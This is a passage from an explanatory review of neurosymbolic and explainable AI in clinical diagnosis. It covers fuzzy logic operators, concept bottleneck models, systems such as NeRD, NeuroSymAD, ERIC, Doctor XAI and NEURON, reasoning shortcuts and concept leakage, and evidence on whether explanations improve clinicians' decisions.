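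| Minimum (Gödel) | the smaller of a and b | 0.80 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.70 | +0.010 | +0.010 |

If the scores are probabilities, the product is the chance that both findings are present, provided they are independent. Without that assumption, the other two results are the upper and lower limits on that chance. It can't exceed 0.80, the chance of the less likely finding, and it can't be below 0.70, because one finding is absent 10 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, so at least one is absent at most 30 percent of the time. Findings that share a cause tend to occur together, so the true figure may well be above 0.72.

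De Smet and De Raedt base their proposed definition of neurosymbolic inference on this kind of calculation. The network assigns a degree of belief to each combination of findings, and the logic selects the combinations that satisfy the formula. Here the degrees of belief are 0.72 for both findings, 0.18 for an enlarged heart alone, 0.08 for an obscured diaphragm alone and 0.02 for neither. Only the first combination satisfies "enlarged heart and obscured diaphragm", so the answer is 0.72. If several combinations satisfied the formula, the system would add up its degrees of belief in them.

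A radiologist can check the scores and the rule. If she sees that the heart is a normal size and sets its score to 0, all three versions give 0. If she instead confirms that the diaphragm is obscured and sets that score to 1, all three give 0.9.

She can also object to the rule itself. Pneumonia and cancer can cause effusions too, often in patients with normal-sized hearts, and a system with only this rule would miss those effusions. In a black-box model, the same gap might go unnoticed until someone counted the missed cases.

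### Why a graded "and" helps with training

To train a neural network, the software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error on a batch of examples, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this for many batches. If the software rounded every finding to true or false, a tiny change in a detector's score would almost never change the diagnosis, so the calculation would not show which way to shift the detector's weights. The fuzzy versions usually respond to small changes, as the last two columns of the table show. The software can therefore trace an error in the diagnosis back through the rule and correct the detectors.

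*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) describes how to use background knowledge in training. Researchers write the knowledge as formulas and train the network to make them as true as possible, which corrects it when its outputs contradict the knowledge. In principle, a hospital could train the two detectors on X-rays labelled only "effusion" or "no effusion". The detectors may then learn something other than the findings they are named after, a problem the next section covers.

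The formula used for "and" affects which detectors learn. Suppose a patient has an effusion, but the scores for the heart and diaphragm are only 0.3 and 0.4. The product gives 0.12 and passes a correction to both detectors. The minimum gives 0.3 and corrects only the heart detector. The Łukasiewicz version gives 0, and a small change to either score leaves it at 0, so neither detector learns from a case that both got wrong.

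*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) compared the three versions of "and" on 20 small logic problems, and the product consistently did best. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) found that many fuzzy operators, including some of the most popular, are poorly suited to this kind of training, and that the product was the only version of "and" that worked as a base for all the others. However, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that the product's corrections shrink as scores approach 0. If both scores are 0.01, raising one of them by 0.01 raises the result by only 0.0001.

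### Concept bottleneck models

The simplest related design keeps the named findings but doesn't need a written rule. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to grade osteoarthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays. The first part of the network predicts ten findings, or concepts, that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part uses only those ten predictions to assign a grade from 0 to 3. Because the second part is a small neural network, a reader can see which findings went into the grade but not how the model combined them.

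Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the model. Independent training teaches the second part using the radiologists' findings. Sequential training uses the findings predicted by the first part, including its mistakes. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising:

error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts accurately. The root mean square error was 0.435 for independent training and 0.418 for the other two methods, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

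Knee X-rays are a favourable case because radiologists use the same findings to decide the grade. On a task with 200 bird species and 112 concepts, the independent and sequential bottlenecks misidentified 24 percent of the photographs, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network. Joint training reduced the bottleneck's error rate to 19.9 percent.

A bottleneck lets a clinician correct a finding and see the grade change. To test this, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part in this simulation, but most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so the corrections were roughly as good as one person could make.

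Corrections don't always help. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so that joint training largely ignored the concepts, entering the true findings made the grades slightly worse. The number labelled "bone spur" no longer closely tracked bone spurs, although a clinician couldn't see this from the label, and the second part had learned to use whatever information the number did contain.

As with SHAP, none of this shows what would help the patient. If swelling were one of the concepts, setting it to 0 might lower the grade even if reducing the swelling would not improve the arthritis.

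The main drawback is that someone has to label every concept on every training image. Researchers can avoid this by training an ordinary network and searching it for the concepts afterwards, but Koh and colleagues found that this recovered the knee findings less accurately. The correlation with the radiologists' values was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck.

### NeRD turns rules into written reasoning

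A bottleneck model with 28 concepts gives the clinician 28 scores to check. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeRD*, tried to produce a short written argument instead, for photographs of skin lesions. NeRD, short for Neuro-Symbolic Rule Distillation, works in four steps:

1. A program learns rules that link pairs of concepts to a diagnosis, of the form "this feature is present and that one is absent". It learns them from labelled images, with graded versions of "and", "or" and "not".
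2. For each training image, NeRD keeps the rules that support the correct diagnosis and hold for that image. It then merges them and removes repetition.
3. A fixed template turns what is left into text, which lists the findings that are present, then the relevant ones that are absent, and then the diagnosis.
4. Researchers use these texts to train a language model that can read images, Qwen3-VL-8B.

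For a new patient, the language model writes both the findings and the diagnosis. The rules shaped its training but don't run at this stage, so a particular diagnosis isn't guaranteed to follow from them.

| | Melanoma or not (395 images) | Benign or malignant (644 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of an ordinary image network | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy of a jointly trained concept bottleneck | 79.5% | 88.4% |
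| Accuracy of NeRD | 80.8% | 88.7% |
| Findings that NeRD stated correctly | 76.8% | 94.1% |

NeRD got four fewer images right than the ordinary network on the melanoma task and four more on the other, so their accuracy was about equal. NeRD scored higher on F1, which accounts for both missed cancers and false alarms (60.0 against 55.0, and 61.7 against 55.0). But the ordinary network was a much older design, and the comparison did not include a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained only on the diagnoses, which would have shown what the rules added.

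On the melanoma images, nearly a quarter of the findings in NeRD's explanations were wrong. Each explanation had about six findings, so a dermatologist would typically have to correct one or two.

Yang and colleagues also asked five people trained in dermatology to guess the diagnosis from the text alone. Scores could range from −2 for a confident wrong answer to +2 for a confident right one. NeRD's texts averaged 1.17 on melanoma and 0.94 on the other task, while texts that listed every concept averaged 0.67 and 0.81. But these were the training texts, and NeRD had selected the findings in them using rules for the correct diagnosis. The result therefore shows that the selection makes a persuasive summary when the diagnosis is already known, but not how well the language model's own explanations would do.

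In a final test, the researchers corrected the wrong findings in the text and had the model produce a new diagnosis. They did the same with a concept bottleneck:

| | Concept bottleneck | NeRD |
|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosed images corrected | 82 | 73 |
| Average corrections per image | 6.56 | 2.26 |
| Accuracy before | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy after | 83.0% | 85.8% |

NeRD needed about a third as many corrections per image, which would matter in a busy clinic. But the researchers only corrected images that the model had misdiagnosed, so accuracy could not fall. In practice, a clinician doesn't know which diagnoses are wrong and might make some correct ones wrong. The gain of five percentage points also means only 20 of the 73 diagnoses changed. In the other 53 cases, the model repeated the wrong diagnosis even after every wrong finding in its text was corrected, which suggests that much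 of what determines its answer isn't in the text.

### Rules that adjust a brain scan

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) built NeuroSymAD to separate people with Alzheimer's disease or late mild cognitive impairment from people with milder problems or none. A neural network reads an MRI scan and gives two scores, one for "normal" and one for "Alzheimer's". Rules then correct these scores using details from the patient's history, such as age, education, smoking and other illnesses.

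A language model drafts the rules from clinical guidelines, research papers and textbooks, and the system turns each one into a formula with adjustable numbers. The rule for age is:

δ_age = α · σ((age − T₁)/τ) + β · max(0, age − T₂)

The first term is an S-shaped curve that rises around age T₁, where α sets its height and τ sets how gradually it rises. The second term is zero up to age T₂ and then grows by β for each further year of age. With invented values of α = 1, T₁ = 65, τ = 5, β = 0.05 and T₂ = 80, the rule adds 0.27 at age 60, 0.50 at 65 and 1.23 at 85.

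The medical literature supplies the form of the rule, and training on patient data sets its ages and strengths while fine-tuning the network. The formula allows α to become negative, which would make old age look protective, so someone should check the trained values as well as the wording of the rules.

The system adds up the adjustments from all the rules that apply to a patient. It adds the total, δ, to the Alzheimer's score and subtracts w × δ from the normal score, where w is another trained number. He and colleagues describe a woman aged 86.6 whose scan the network had wrongly read as normal:

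| | Normal score | Alzheimer's score | Probability of Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI network alone | 1.03 | −0.88 | 13% |
| After the rules | −0.79 | 1.99 | 94% |

Fifteen rules applied to the patient, including rules about her age, neurological problems, smoking and cognitive performance. Together they added 2.87 to the Alzheimer's score and subtracted 1.82 from the normal score. The system then converts the scores to probabilities in the standard way.

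A clinician could check each adjustment against the patient's record and correct a wrong entry, such as her smoking status. Because the adjustments add up, the clinician could also easily calculate how much would have to be wrong to change the diagnosis. This patient's total is 2.87, and any total above about 1.17 gives a diagnosis of Alzheimer's, so the clinician would have to reject rules that contribute about 1.70 to reverse it.

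The MRI network remains a black box, and the clinician can see only its scores and a heatmap. A language model writes the report that explains the diagnosis. Fluent text can leave out factors that affected the diagnosis, so it would help if the hospital showed the list of adjustments next to the report.

The rules improved some measures and not others:

| | MRI network alone | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
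| Accuracy | 85.7% | 88.6% |
| Share of Alzheimer's diagnoses that were right | 86.2% | 90.0% |
| Share of Alzheimer's cases found | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Ranking of patients by risk (AUC; 100 is perfect) | 93.4 | 92.6 |

The ranking got slightly worse, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. With this network, the rules may mainly have made the system more cautious about diagnosing Alzheimer's rather than better at telling patients apart. With two other networks, the ranking improved by about one point.

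The comparison also can't show whether the improvement came from using rules, because the networks without rules were given only the scan. The rules added other information, including cognitive performance, which is close to what doctors use to diagnose the disease. A network without rules might have done as well if given the same information.

Rules can also guide a network before it processes the image. SimpleMind, a system that Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe, uses a knowledge base of chest anatomy to determine where a breathing tube should be on an X-ray, then has a network search that area. This helps when there are too few labelled images to train a network to search the whole X-ray.

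### ERIC reads rules out of an X-ray network

The remaining systems leave the diagnosis entirely to a neural network. ERIC (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions) explains neural networks that process images. The layers of these networks consist of kernels, which are small filters that each respond to a visual pattern. According to *ERIC* (2020), the method works even on networks that were not designed to be explainable.

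Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, applied ERIC to a network that distinguishes pleural effusions from healthy chests. They trained the network on 400 X-rays and set aside 80 more. For each image, ERIC measures how strongly each of the 512 kernels in the last convolutional layer responds, and marks the kernel "true" if the response is above that kernel's average. It then builds a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from these true/false marks. Each path through the tree is a rule, here with at most three conditions.

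At this point the rules refer to kernels by codes such as ET and PA. To give these codes meaning, the team trained another network to locate nine anatomical regions, such as the outline of the heart, and labelled each kernel with the region where it usually responded. These labels don't show what a kernel detects in its region, so the team also studied the image textures that went with strong responses. The kernel for the heart's outline, for example, tended to respond when fluid blurred the border.

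The first set of rules used five kernels. Two matched the heart's outline and the upper middle of the chest, two matched the right collarbone, and one matched nothing. An experienced medical professional saw no reason for the last three to indicate an effusion. The team dropped them and added two kernels for the areas where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs:

| | Effusions detected | Healthy chests recognised | Agreement with the network |
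|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 95.0% | 97.5% | |
| First set of rules | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Rules after the expert's changes | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |

Agreement is high, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of the 400 used for training and can't come from the other 80. This suggests that the team measured agreement on the same images it used to build the rules, so agreement could be lower for new patients.

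The expert's changes also show that high agreement with the network is weak evidence that the rules describe how it works. Rules with and without a collarbone imitated the network almost equally well, and a third version with a different kernel for the heart agreed with it 96.8 percent of the time, but they can't all describe how it works. When Ngan and colleagues switched off every kernel that matched an anatomical region, the network's accuracy fell only from 96.2 to 93.0 percent. The kernels without a clear meaning therefore carry much of the same information, and the tidier rules leave them out.

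ERIC's rules are a surrogate, like LIME's formula, except that they cover all patients instead of one. A clinician can inspect the rules, swap kernels and see how accuracy changes. But these edits don't change the network, so if the hospital keeps using it, they only make the explanation more plausible. To benefit from the edits, the hospital would have to use the rules for diagnosis, which are slightly less accurate here, or have developers retrain the network to follow the edited rules.

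### Doctor XAI uses a catalogue of diseases

Doctor XAI explains a model's prediction for one patient. Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020) tested it on Doctor AI, a neural network that reads the diagnosis codes from a patient's past hospital visits and predicts the codes for the next one. Like LIME, Doctor XAI fits a surrogate to the model's predictions for artificial patients, but its surrogate is a decision tree. The explanation is the patient's path through the tree.

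Its symbolic part is ICD-9, a catalogue that arranges diseases in a hierarchy. Doctor XAI first uses the catalogue to find real patients with similar histories. The similarity of two codes, c₁ and c₂, is:

similarity = 2·d(L, R) / [ d(c₁, L) + d(c₂, L) + 2·d(L, R) ]

R is the top of the hierarchy, L is the most specific heading that covers both codes, and d is the number of steps between two points. If two codes are each one step below a shared heading that is three steps from the top, their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. Codes that share only the top have a similarity of 0.

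Doctor XAI then makes artificial patients by deleting related codes together. One patient in the paper has seven codes, which could be kept or deleted in 128 combinations. Many of these would remove one fluid-balance disorder but leave a nearly identical one, so the prediction might not change. The seven codes fall under three headings, and keeping or deleting whole headings gives only eight combinations, each of which tests something a doctor would recognise as a separate condition. This partly addresses the problem of correlated features from the previous section.

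A decision tree can't take a sequence of visits as input, so Doctor XAI turns each code's history into a single number by adding up a value for each visit where the code appears. The latest visit counts 0.5, the one before it 0.25, the one before that 0.125, and so on. In one explanation, the code for acute kidney failure had a value of 0.25 and the rule required more than 0.12, which meant that a doctor had to have recorded kidney failure in at least one of the last three visits.

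Panigutti and colleagues explained predictions for 1,000 intensive care patients and measured how well the tree matched Doctor AI, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Similar real patients used as a starting point | With the disease catalogue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The 0.89 that Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues cite is therefore the best result from three settings, and with 50 starting patients the catalogue made almost no difference. The scores also come from artificial patients, which each version generated differently. Deleting whole groups of codes may simply produce patients whose predictions are easier to imitate.

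For the real patients, the tree's predictions matched Doctor AI's almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure covers 272 groups of diagnoses, and Doctor AI predicts only ten for each patient, so a tree that predicted none would still score 0.96.

Doctor AI was not very accurate on these data. Its ten predictions included 35 percent of the diagnoses that patients went on to receive, while a list of each patient's most frequent past diagnoses included 38 percent. Doctor AI did better with 20 or 30 predictions, and the team wasn't trying to build a good predictor. But a clinician who read a clear rule about kidney failure could not tell from the rule that the prediction behind it was so weak.

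Panigutti and colleagues call Doctor XAI a post-hoc method, and it would work on any model that uses diagnosis codes. Under the stricter definitions it might not count as neurosymbolic, because the logic plays no part in the prediction. A clinician can see which past diagnoses Doctor XAI's rule mentions, correct a miscoded one and rerun Doctor AI. But changing a medically absurd rule would not affect the next prediction.

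## Are neurosymbolic explanations more faithful?

When a system computes a diagnosis with a rule and displays that rule, the explanation of that step is faithful by construction. But a neural network usually supplies the findings that go into the rule, and a detector named "enlarged heart" may respond to something else. Its score may also carry information that does not appear in the rules. Some systems described as neurosymbolic make predictions without using any rules.

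### What a rule can show that SHAP can't

For the invented sepsis patient, SHAP gives lactate and blood pressure 0.20 each, which hides their joint effect. A rule can express that effect directly: if lactate is high and blood pressure is low, add 0.40. The rule requires no surrogate whose fit must be checked, no random sampling and no choice of baseline.

Miladinović, Biscontin and colleagues (2026), in *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support in Multimodal Assessment*, built a system that works this way from start to finish. It helps doctors assess children for cerebral visual impairment, which is poor sight caused by the brain rather than the eye. The team encoded the test results of 62 children as facts, and the system uses rules to combine the support from eye movements, the visual field and the brain's electrical response to images. If each of these has a weight of 0.75,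 a child with abnormal results in all three gets a combined support of 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.984. A doctor can trace that number back to the three results.

The explanation is completely faithful, but the conclusion may still be wrong. One clinician on the team chose the weights because no guideline gives any, and the team had no independent diagnosis to compare the output with. The 0.984 looks like a probability of disease but isn't one. The formula also counts the three abnormalities as separate evidence, although a single brain injury could cause all of them. Miladinović and colleagues caution that being able to trace an output doesn't make the encoded knowledge clinically valid.

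The system also relies on scans and tests that doctors had already interpreted. The problem is harder when a neural network interprets them, because nothing guarantees that what the network detects matches the label it gives the finding.

### How two detectors can swap names

The pleural effusion rule requires an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm. Suppose a hospital trains the two detectors only on whether each X-ray shows an effusion. The detector named "enlarged heart" could learn to find obscured diaphragms, and the other could learn to find enlarged hearts. The rule needs both findings, so the swap doesn't change any diagnosis. More X-rays with the same labels wouldn't fix the swap, because it causes no errors for training to correct.

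The swap matters as soon as someone uses the explanation. For a patient with an obscured diaphragm and a normal heart, the swapped detectors might report 0.9 for the heart and 0.1 for the diaphragm. The rule multiplies these to get 0.09, which means no effusion. If a radiologist sees that the diaphragm is obscured and sets the diaphragm score to 1, this accurate correction raises the result to 0.9 and produces a wrong diagnosis.

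Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut. The model fits the training labels as well as any model could, but its concepts don't have their intended meanings. In their driving example, a car that must stop for pedestrians or red lights learns to classify pedestrians as red lights, and still always stops correctly. If developers reuse its detectors in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians.

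They also worked out how to count shortcuts. In simplified form, the formula is:

number of solutions = Σ over α of 1[ rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data ]

Here g is a patient's true findings, and α is one way of translating true findings into detector outputs. The bracket equals 1 if that translation gives the right label for every patient, and 0 otherwise. For the effusion rule, α must translate the presence of both findings into yes and yes. It can translate each of the other three combinations into anything except yes and yes, which leaves three options for each. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts. In one shortcut, one detector alone determines the label and the other always outputs yes.

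The same count shows how much various remedies would help:

| What the hospital trains on | Solutions, including the intended one |
|---|---|
| Effusion labels only | 27 |
| Effusion labels, and labels for the enlarged heart | 4 |
| Effusion labels, and a second rule that flags patients with either finding | 4 |
| Effusion labels, and labels for both findings | 1 |
| Effusion labels only, but each detector can respond only to its own finding | 1 |

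The second rule also allows the swap, because "or" treats the two findings alike, just as "and" does. A rule that used only the heart finding would prevent it. The result in the last row depends on the training data containing every combination of findings. If the two findings always occurred together, one detector could again always be on.

### How often shortcuts happen, and what it costs to prevent them

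Marconato and colleagues tested three neurosymbolic methods on adding two handwritten digits, with every possible pair of digits in the training data. For each method, they trained networks until 30 had near-perfect results. Between 83 and 100 percent of those networks had learned a shortcut. None learned one when the team made the network read each digit separately. Findings on an X-ray, however, are harder to separate than digits because they overlap and often share a cause.

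Another test used real driving scenes with 21 concepts and a method that guarantees that predictions obey the rules. Trained without concept labels, the model had an F1 score of 71.4 for the driving actions but only 39.4 for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Choosing the version with the higher action score would therefore have meant choosing the less trustworthy explanations. Even with labels, the concept predictions were far from reliable, partly because the human annotations for some concepts were poor.

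Inspecting the rules can reveal the risk in advance, since shortcuts often come from symmetries like the one in "A and B". But *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy on new patients doesn't show whether a model has learned a shortcut either. The direct check is to compare the detectors' outputs with a doctor's labels, at least on a sample.

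Full labelling is expensive. Labelling ten findings on each of the 36,369 knee X-rays in the concept bottleneck study requires more than 360,000 labels. Singh and colleagues decided against training their own concept detectors for Alzheimer's speech recordings because clinical data are scarce and annotation costs too much.

A few labels can sometimes greatly improve concept detection. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), one labelled example per concept raised the concept F1 from 4 to 96 percent on a digit task. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that labelling 1 percent of the data was enough for simple concepts such as shape and size, but that concepts with more varied appearance needed more labels. Most medical findings probably belong to the second group. A rule that needs several concepts can also fail if just one of them is badly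 detected. The August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues still describes finding effective remedies that need little annotation as an open problem.

### When a score carries more than its name

A detector that responds to the right finding can still pass on information about other things, a problem called concept leakage. For example, scores of 0.02 and 0.10 for "bone spur" both mean that a spur is unlikely. But if the difference between them reflects the patient's age or the X-ray machine, the next part of the model can use that information, and the explanation will include only bone spurs.

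*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a model that had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no. Those answers give no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so the model should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

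The concept scores contained much more information than yes or no. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a higher score for 4 than one that looks nothing like it, so the two scores together describe the digit's general shape. The second part of the model learned to tell odd from even using these scores. Joint training did not cause this, because the researchers had trained the concept detectors first, without odd or even labels.

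In another of their experiments, closer to a clinical worry, the right answer was yes if at least two of three independent signs were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the signs. An ordinary network given the true yes/no values of those two signs scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the concept model scored 0.999. The concept model had passed information about the third sign through its scores for the other two, so an explanation listing two findings would have hidden a third that often decided the answer.

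Leakage can also affect written rules. The heart-and-diaphragm rule misses effusions in patients with normal hearts. If developers train its detectors on effusion labels, training pushes the heart detector to give those patients high scores, which improves the diagnosis but makes the stated reason false.

Researchers detect leakage by comparing predicted concepts with true ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes training one simple classifier on the true concept values and another on the model's scores, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the scores predict the answer better than the truth does, they contain something extra. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns the idea into a measure, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes as:

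I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Y is the answer, C is the true concept and Ĉ is the model's score for it.

A low leakage score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's explanations are faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, three of which scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain the answer.

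The obvious remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the next step. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) tested this on pictures of birds and everyday objects, and it lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. Park's own design also uses yes/no concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together, and it was more accurate than the unrounded version on all three image datasets. The loss of accuracy from rounding therefore looks avoidable, at least for such pictures. Rounding may not stop all leakage, though. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts could still capture a surprising amount about the data. When the list of concepts is incomplete, blocking the extra information can also make the model much less accurate, so it is better to find the missing concept and add it.

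### Wrong rules and opaque detectors

An outdated rule can give a wrong answer even when the findings it is applied to are correct. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, reviewed 21 systems that pair a language model with rules, ontologies or networks of medical facts. The most common weakness, found in eight systems, was outdated knowledge. Seven had trouble matching ordinary language to formal terms, including one that couldn't match the phrase "liver gunk". In six, the symbolic part failed to catch false statements from the language model, such as the claim that exercise causes sepsis.

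People have to keep the rules up to date. Experts took 18 months to encode the cancer-staging rules for one system in the review. A language model can draft rules much faster, as in the Alzheimer's system NeuroSymAD, but someone then has to check them. Anyone who reads a rule at least has a chance to notice that it is wrong.

The reader cannot check the detector this way. "Enlarged heart: 0.9" gives no reason for the 0.9, so a hospital that wants one has to use heatmaps, SHAP or LIME, though now only to explain a single finding. This is still an improvement, because a radiologist can look at the heart and disagree, while nobody can verify a 65 percent risk of sepsis by looking at a patient. Rules extracted from a trained network, like ERIC's, are surrogates and need the same fidelity tests as LIME's formula.

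### NEURON: an ontology, SHAP and a language model

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, combined several of these tools to predict which intensive care patients with acute heart failure would die in hospital. The system produces a written explanation for clinicians, but each step in producing it can reduce fidelity.

The symbolic part of NEURON is SNOMED CT, a catalogue of coded clinical terms linked by "is a" relations (pneumonia is a lung disease, for example). NEURON gives each term coordinates, so that related terms lie close together, and averages the coordinates of a patient's codes into 32 numbers. It also counts the codes in broad categories. An ordinary model such as XGBoost then makes the prediction from these numbers, the counts and 18 standard features, including age, urine output and blood pressure. The prediction uses no rules, and the 32 numbers have no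 clinical names, so at this stage SNOMED CT has made the model harder to read.

The next step is SHAP, which has the limits described earlier. NEURON merges the 32 attributions for the coordinates into one item because nobody could interpret them separately. The narratives covered 94 percent of the total attribution of the leading features, but this check excluded the merged item. If that item held half of the total, the same narrative would cover only 47 percent.

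A language model then writes the explanation from the SHAP ranking, the patient's values, the SNOMED terms, a table of clinical thresholds and the clinical notes. The prediction model never receives the notes, so nothing the narrative takes from them can be a reason for the score. The language model's instructions also forbid mentioning SHAP or attributions, which makes it hard for readers to separate the prediction model's reasons from general medical knowledge. In the sample narrative, low oxygen is "likely due to pulmonary edema", or fluid in the lungs. This is the language model's clinical inference, which may well be true of the patient but doesn't describe how XGBoost or any other prediction model calculated the score.

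To limit made-up information, ordinary program code writes out the main features and their values before they reach the language model. The model still added information found in none of its sources. The output of a smaller model the team tried sometimes listed dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the circulation, as current treatments when the patient's record showed neither.

For the evaluation, a second language model rated the narratives and a plain-text version of the SHAP results from 0 to 1:

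| | SHAP as text | NEURON's narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues present the average as a substantial improvement over SHAP, but almost none of the improvement comes from faithfulness, where the difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. The judge rated the narrative as more readable but no more faithful. These ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness, because nobody tested whether removing the features named in the narrative changed the prediction. The 30 runs reused the same patient data, so they show how much the wording varies, not how well the system works across patients. No clinicians took part, though the team plans a study with them.

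### Are they as accurate as black boxes?

NEURON's ontology features improved its ranking of patients by risk. The ranking score rose from 0.73 to 0.77 with XGBoost and by 0.02 or 0.03 with three other models. At the cut-off the team used, however, XGBoost identified 18 percent of the patients who died, down from 20 percent without the ontology features. The standard features cover the first 24 hours in intensive care, while the SNOMED codes describe the whole admission, so some of the gain may come from diagnoses that doctors recorded later.

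Other comparisons mostly favour neurosymbolic systems, but they are rough. In the review by Gorenshtein and colleagues, 14 studies compared a neurosymbolic system with a baseline, and the median improvement was 21.9 percent. The gains were largest where the symbolic part could reject an answer and make the language model try again. This checking took 2 to 88 seconds per query, and one study reported a hundredfold increase in cost. The baselines ranged from language models without rules to older software, so the median doesn't measure the advantage over the best black box. The review also rates risk of bias inconsistently, with all 21 studies rated high in the text but 15 of them rated low in the table.

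A neurosymbolic system can score highly because the test measures agreement with rules it already contains. *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* reports 96.7 percent accuracy in managing acute gallbladder inflammation, compared with 82.3 percent for general surgeons. Accuracy here meant agreement with a published guideline that was built into the system.

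Rules can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) estimates that a language model alone would flag about 762 patients for a manual eligibility check, 716 of them wrongly. Adding a logic program to check the model's work would save much of that manual checking by cutting the list to 268, with 230 wrongly flagged. But subtracting the false positives leaves 46 eligible patients on the first list and 38 on the second, so about one in six of the eligible patients the language model found would lose their chance of a place in a trial.

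*Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity*, a review of research on muscle stiffness, reports accuracies of 74 to 96 percent for simpler, readable models (decision trees, fuzzy logic and linear regression) and 87 to 95 percent for black-box models. These figures come from different studies with different patients, but together with the knee X-ray results, they suggest that readable models need not be much less accurate when doctors already know which findings matter.

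### Use in hospitals

There is very little evidence from real care. *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system* is presented as an implementation study, but it covered one patient with macular degeneration and 24 documents, some of which the developers had also used to refine the rules. Aravindkumar and colleagues tested a system for keratoconus, a disease that distorts the cornea, on 20 eyes. The system scored 0.95 for ranking, and its reports scored 4.8 on a rating scale.

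Larger datasets exist, but they consist mostly of old records, exam questions and written cases. Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed 21 systems, of which only 9 had been tested on independent data, and they list none as a prospective study. They call for trials that measure whether such systems prevent errors, save time and make patients safer.

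## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Explanations don't reliably improve clinicians' decisions. Clinicians generally like explanations, can read simple ones and often follow a model's advice more closely when it comes with one. But in most of the experiments below that compared predictions with and without explanations, the explanations made little difference to how often clinicians were right. Those experiments tested heatmaps, similar images or text from a language model, so there is very little evidence on whether SHAP or LIME improves accuracy.

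Studies of explanations measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Understanding is whether clinicians can tell what an explanation shows. Acceptance is how far they move towards the model's advice. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Accuracy is whether the final decision is right. Understanding, acceptance and trust can all be high when the decision is wrong. For example, if a sepsis score is wrong about a patient, a doctor can read its SHAP chart correctly, find it convincing and start a treatment the patient doesn't need.

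### Can clinicians read a SHAP chart?

Explanations can improve clinicians' decisions when the displays are simple. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, on real patient cases. Two of the researchers also led the validation study of Sepsis ImmunoScore, which displays SHAP values to hospital staff. Each clinician completed eight assessments and saw the screen with and without SHAP values.

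The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments, or 98 percent. In all 240, they said the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had produced its result. All 30 clinicians preferred the screen that included the values.

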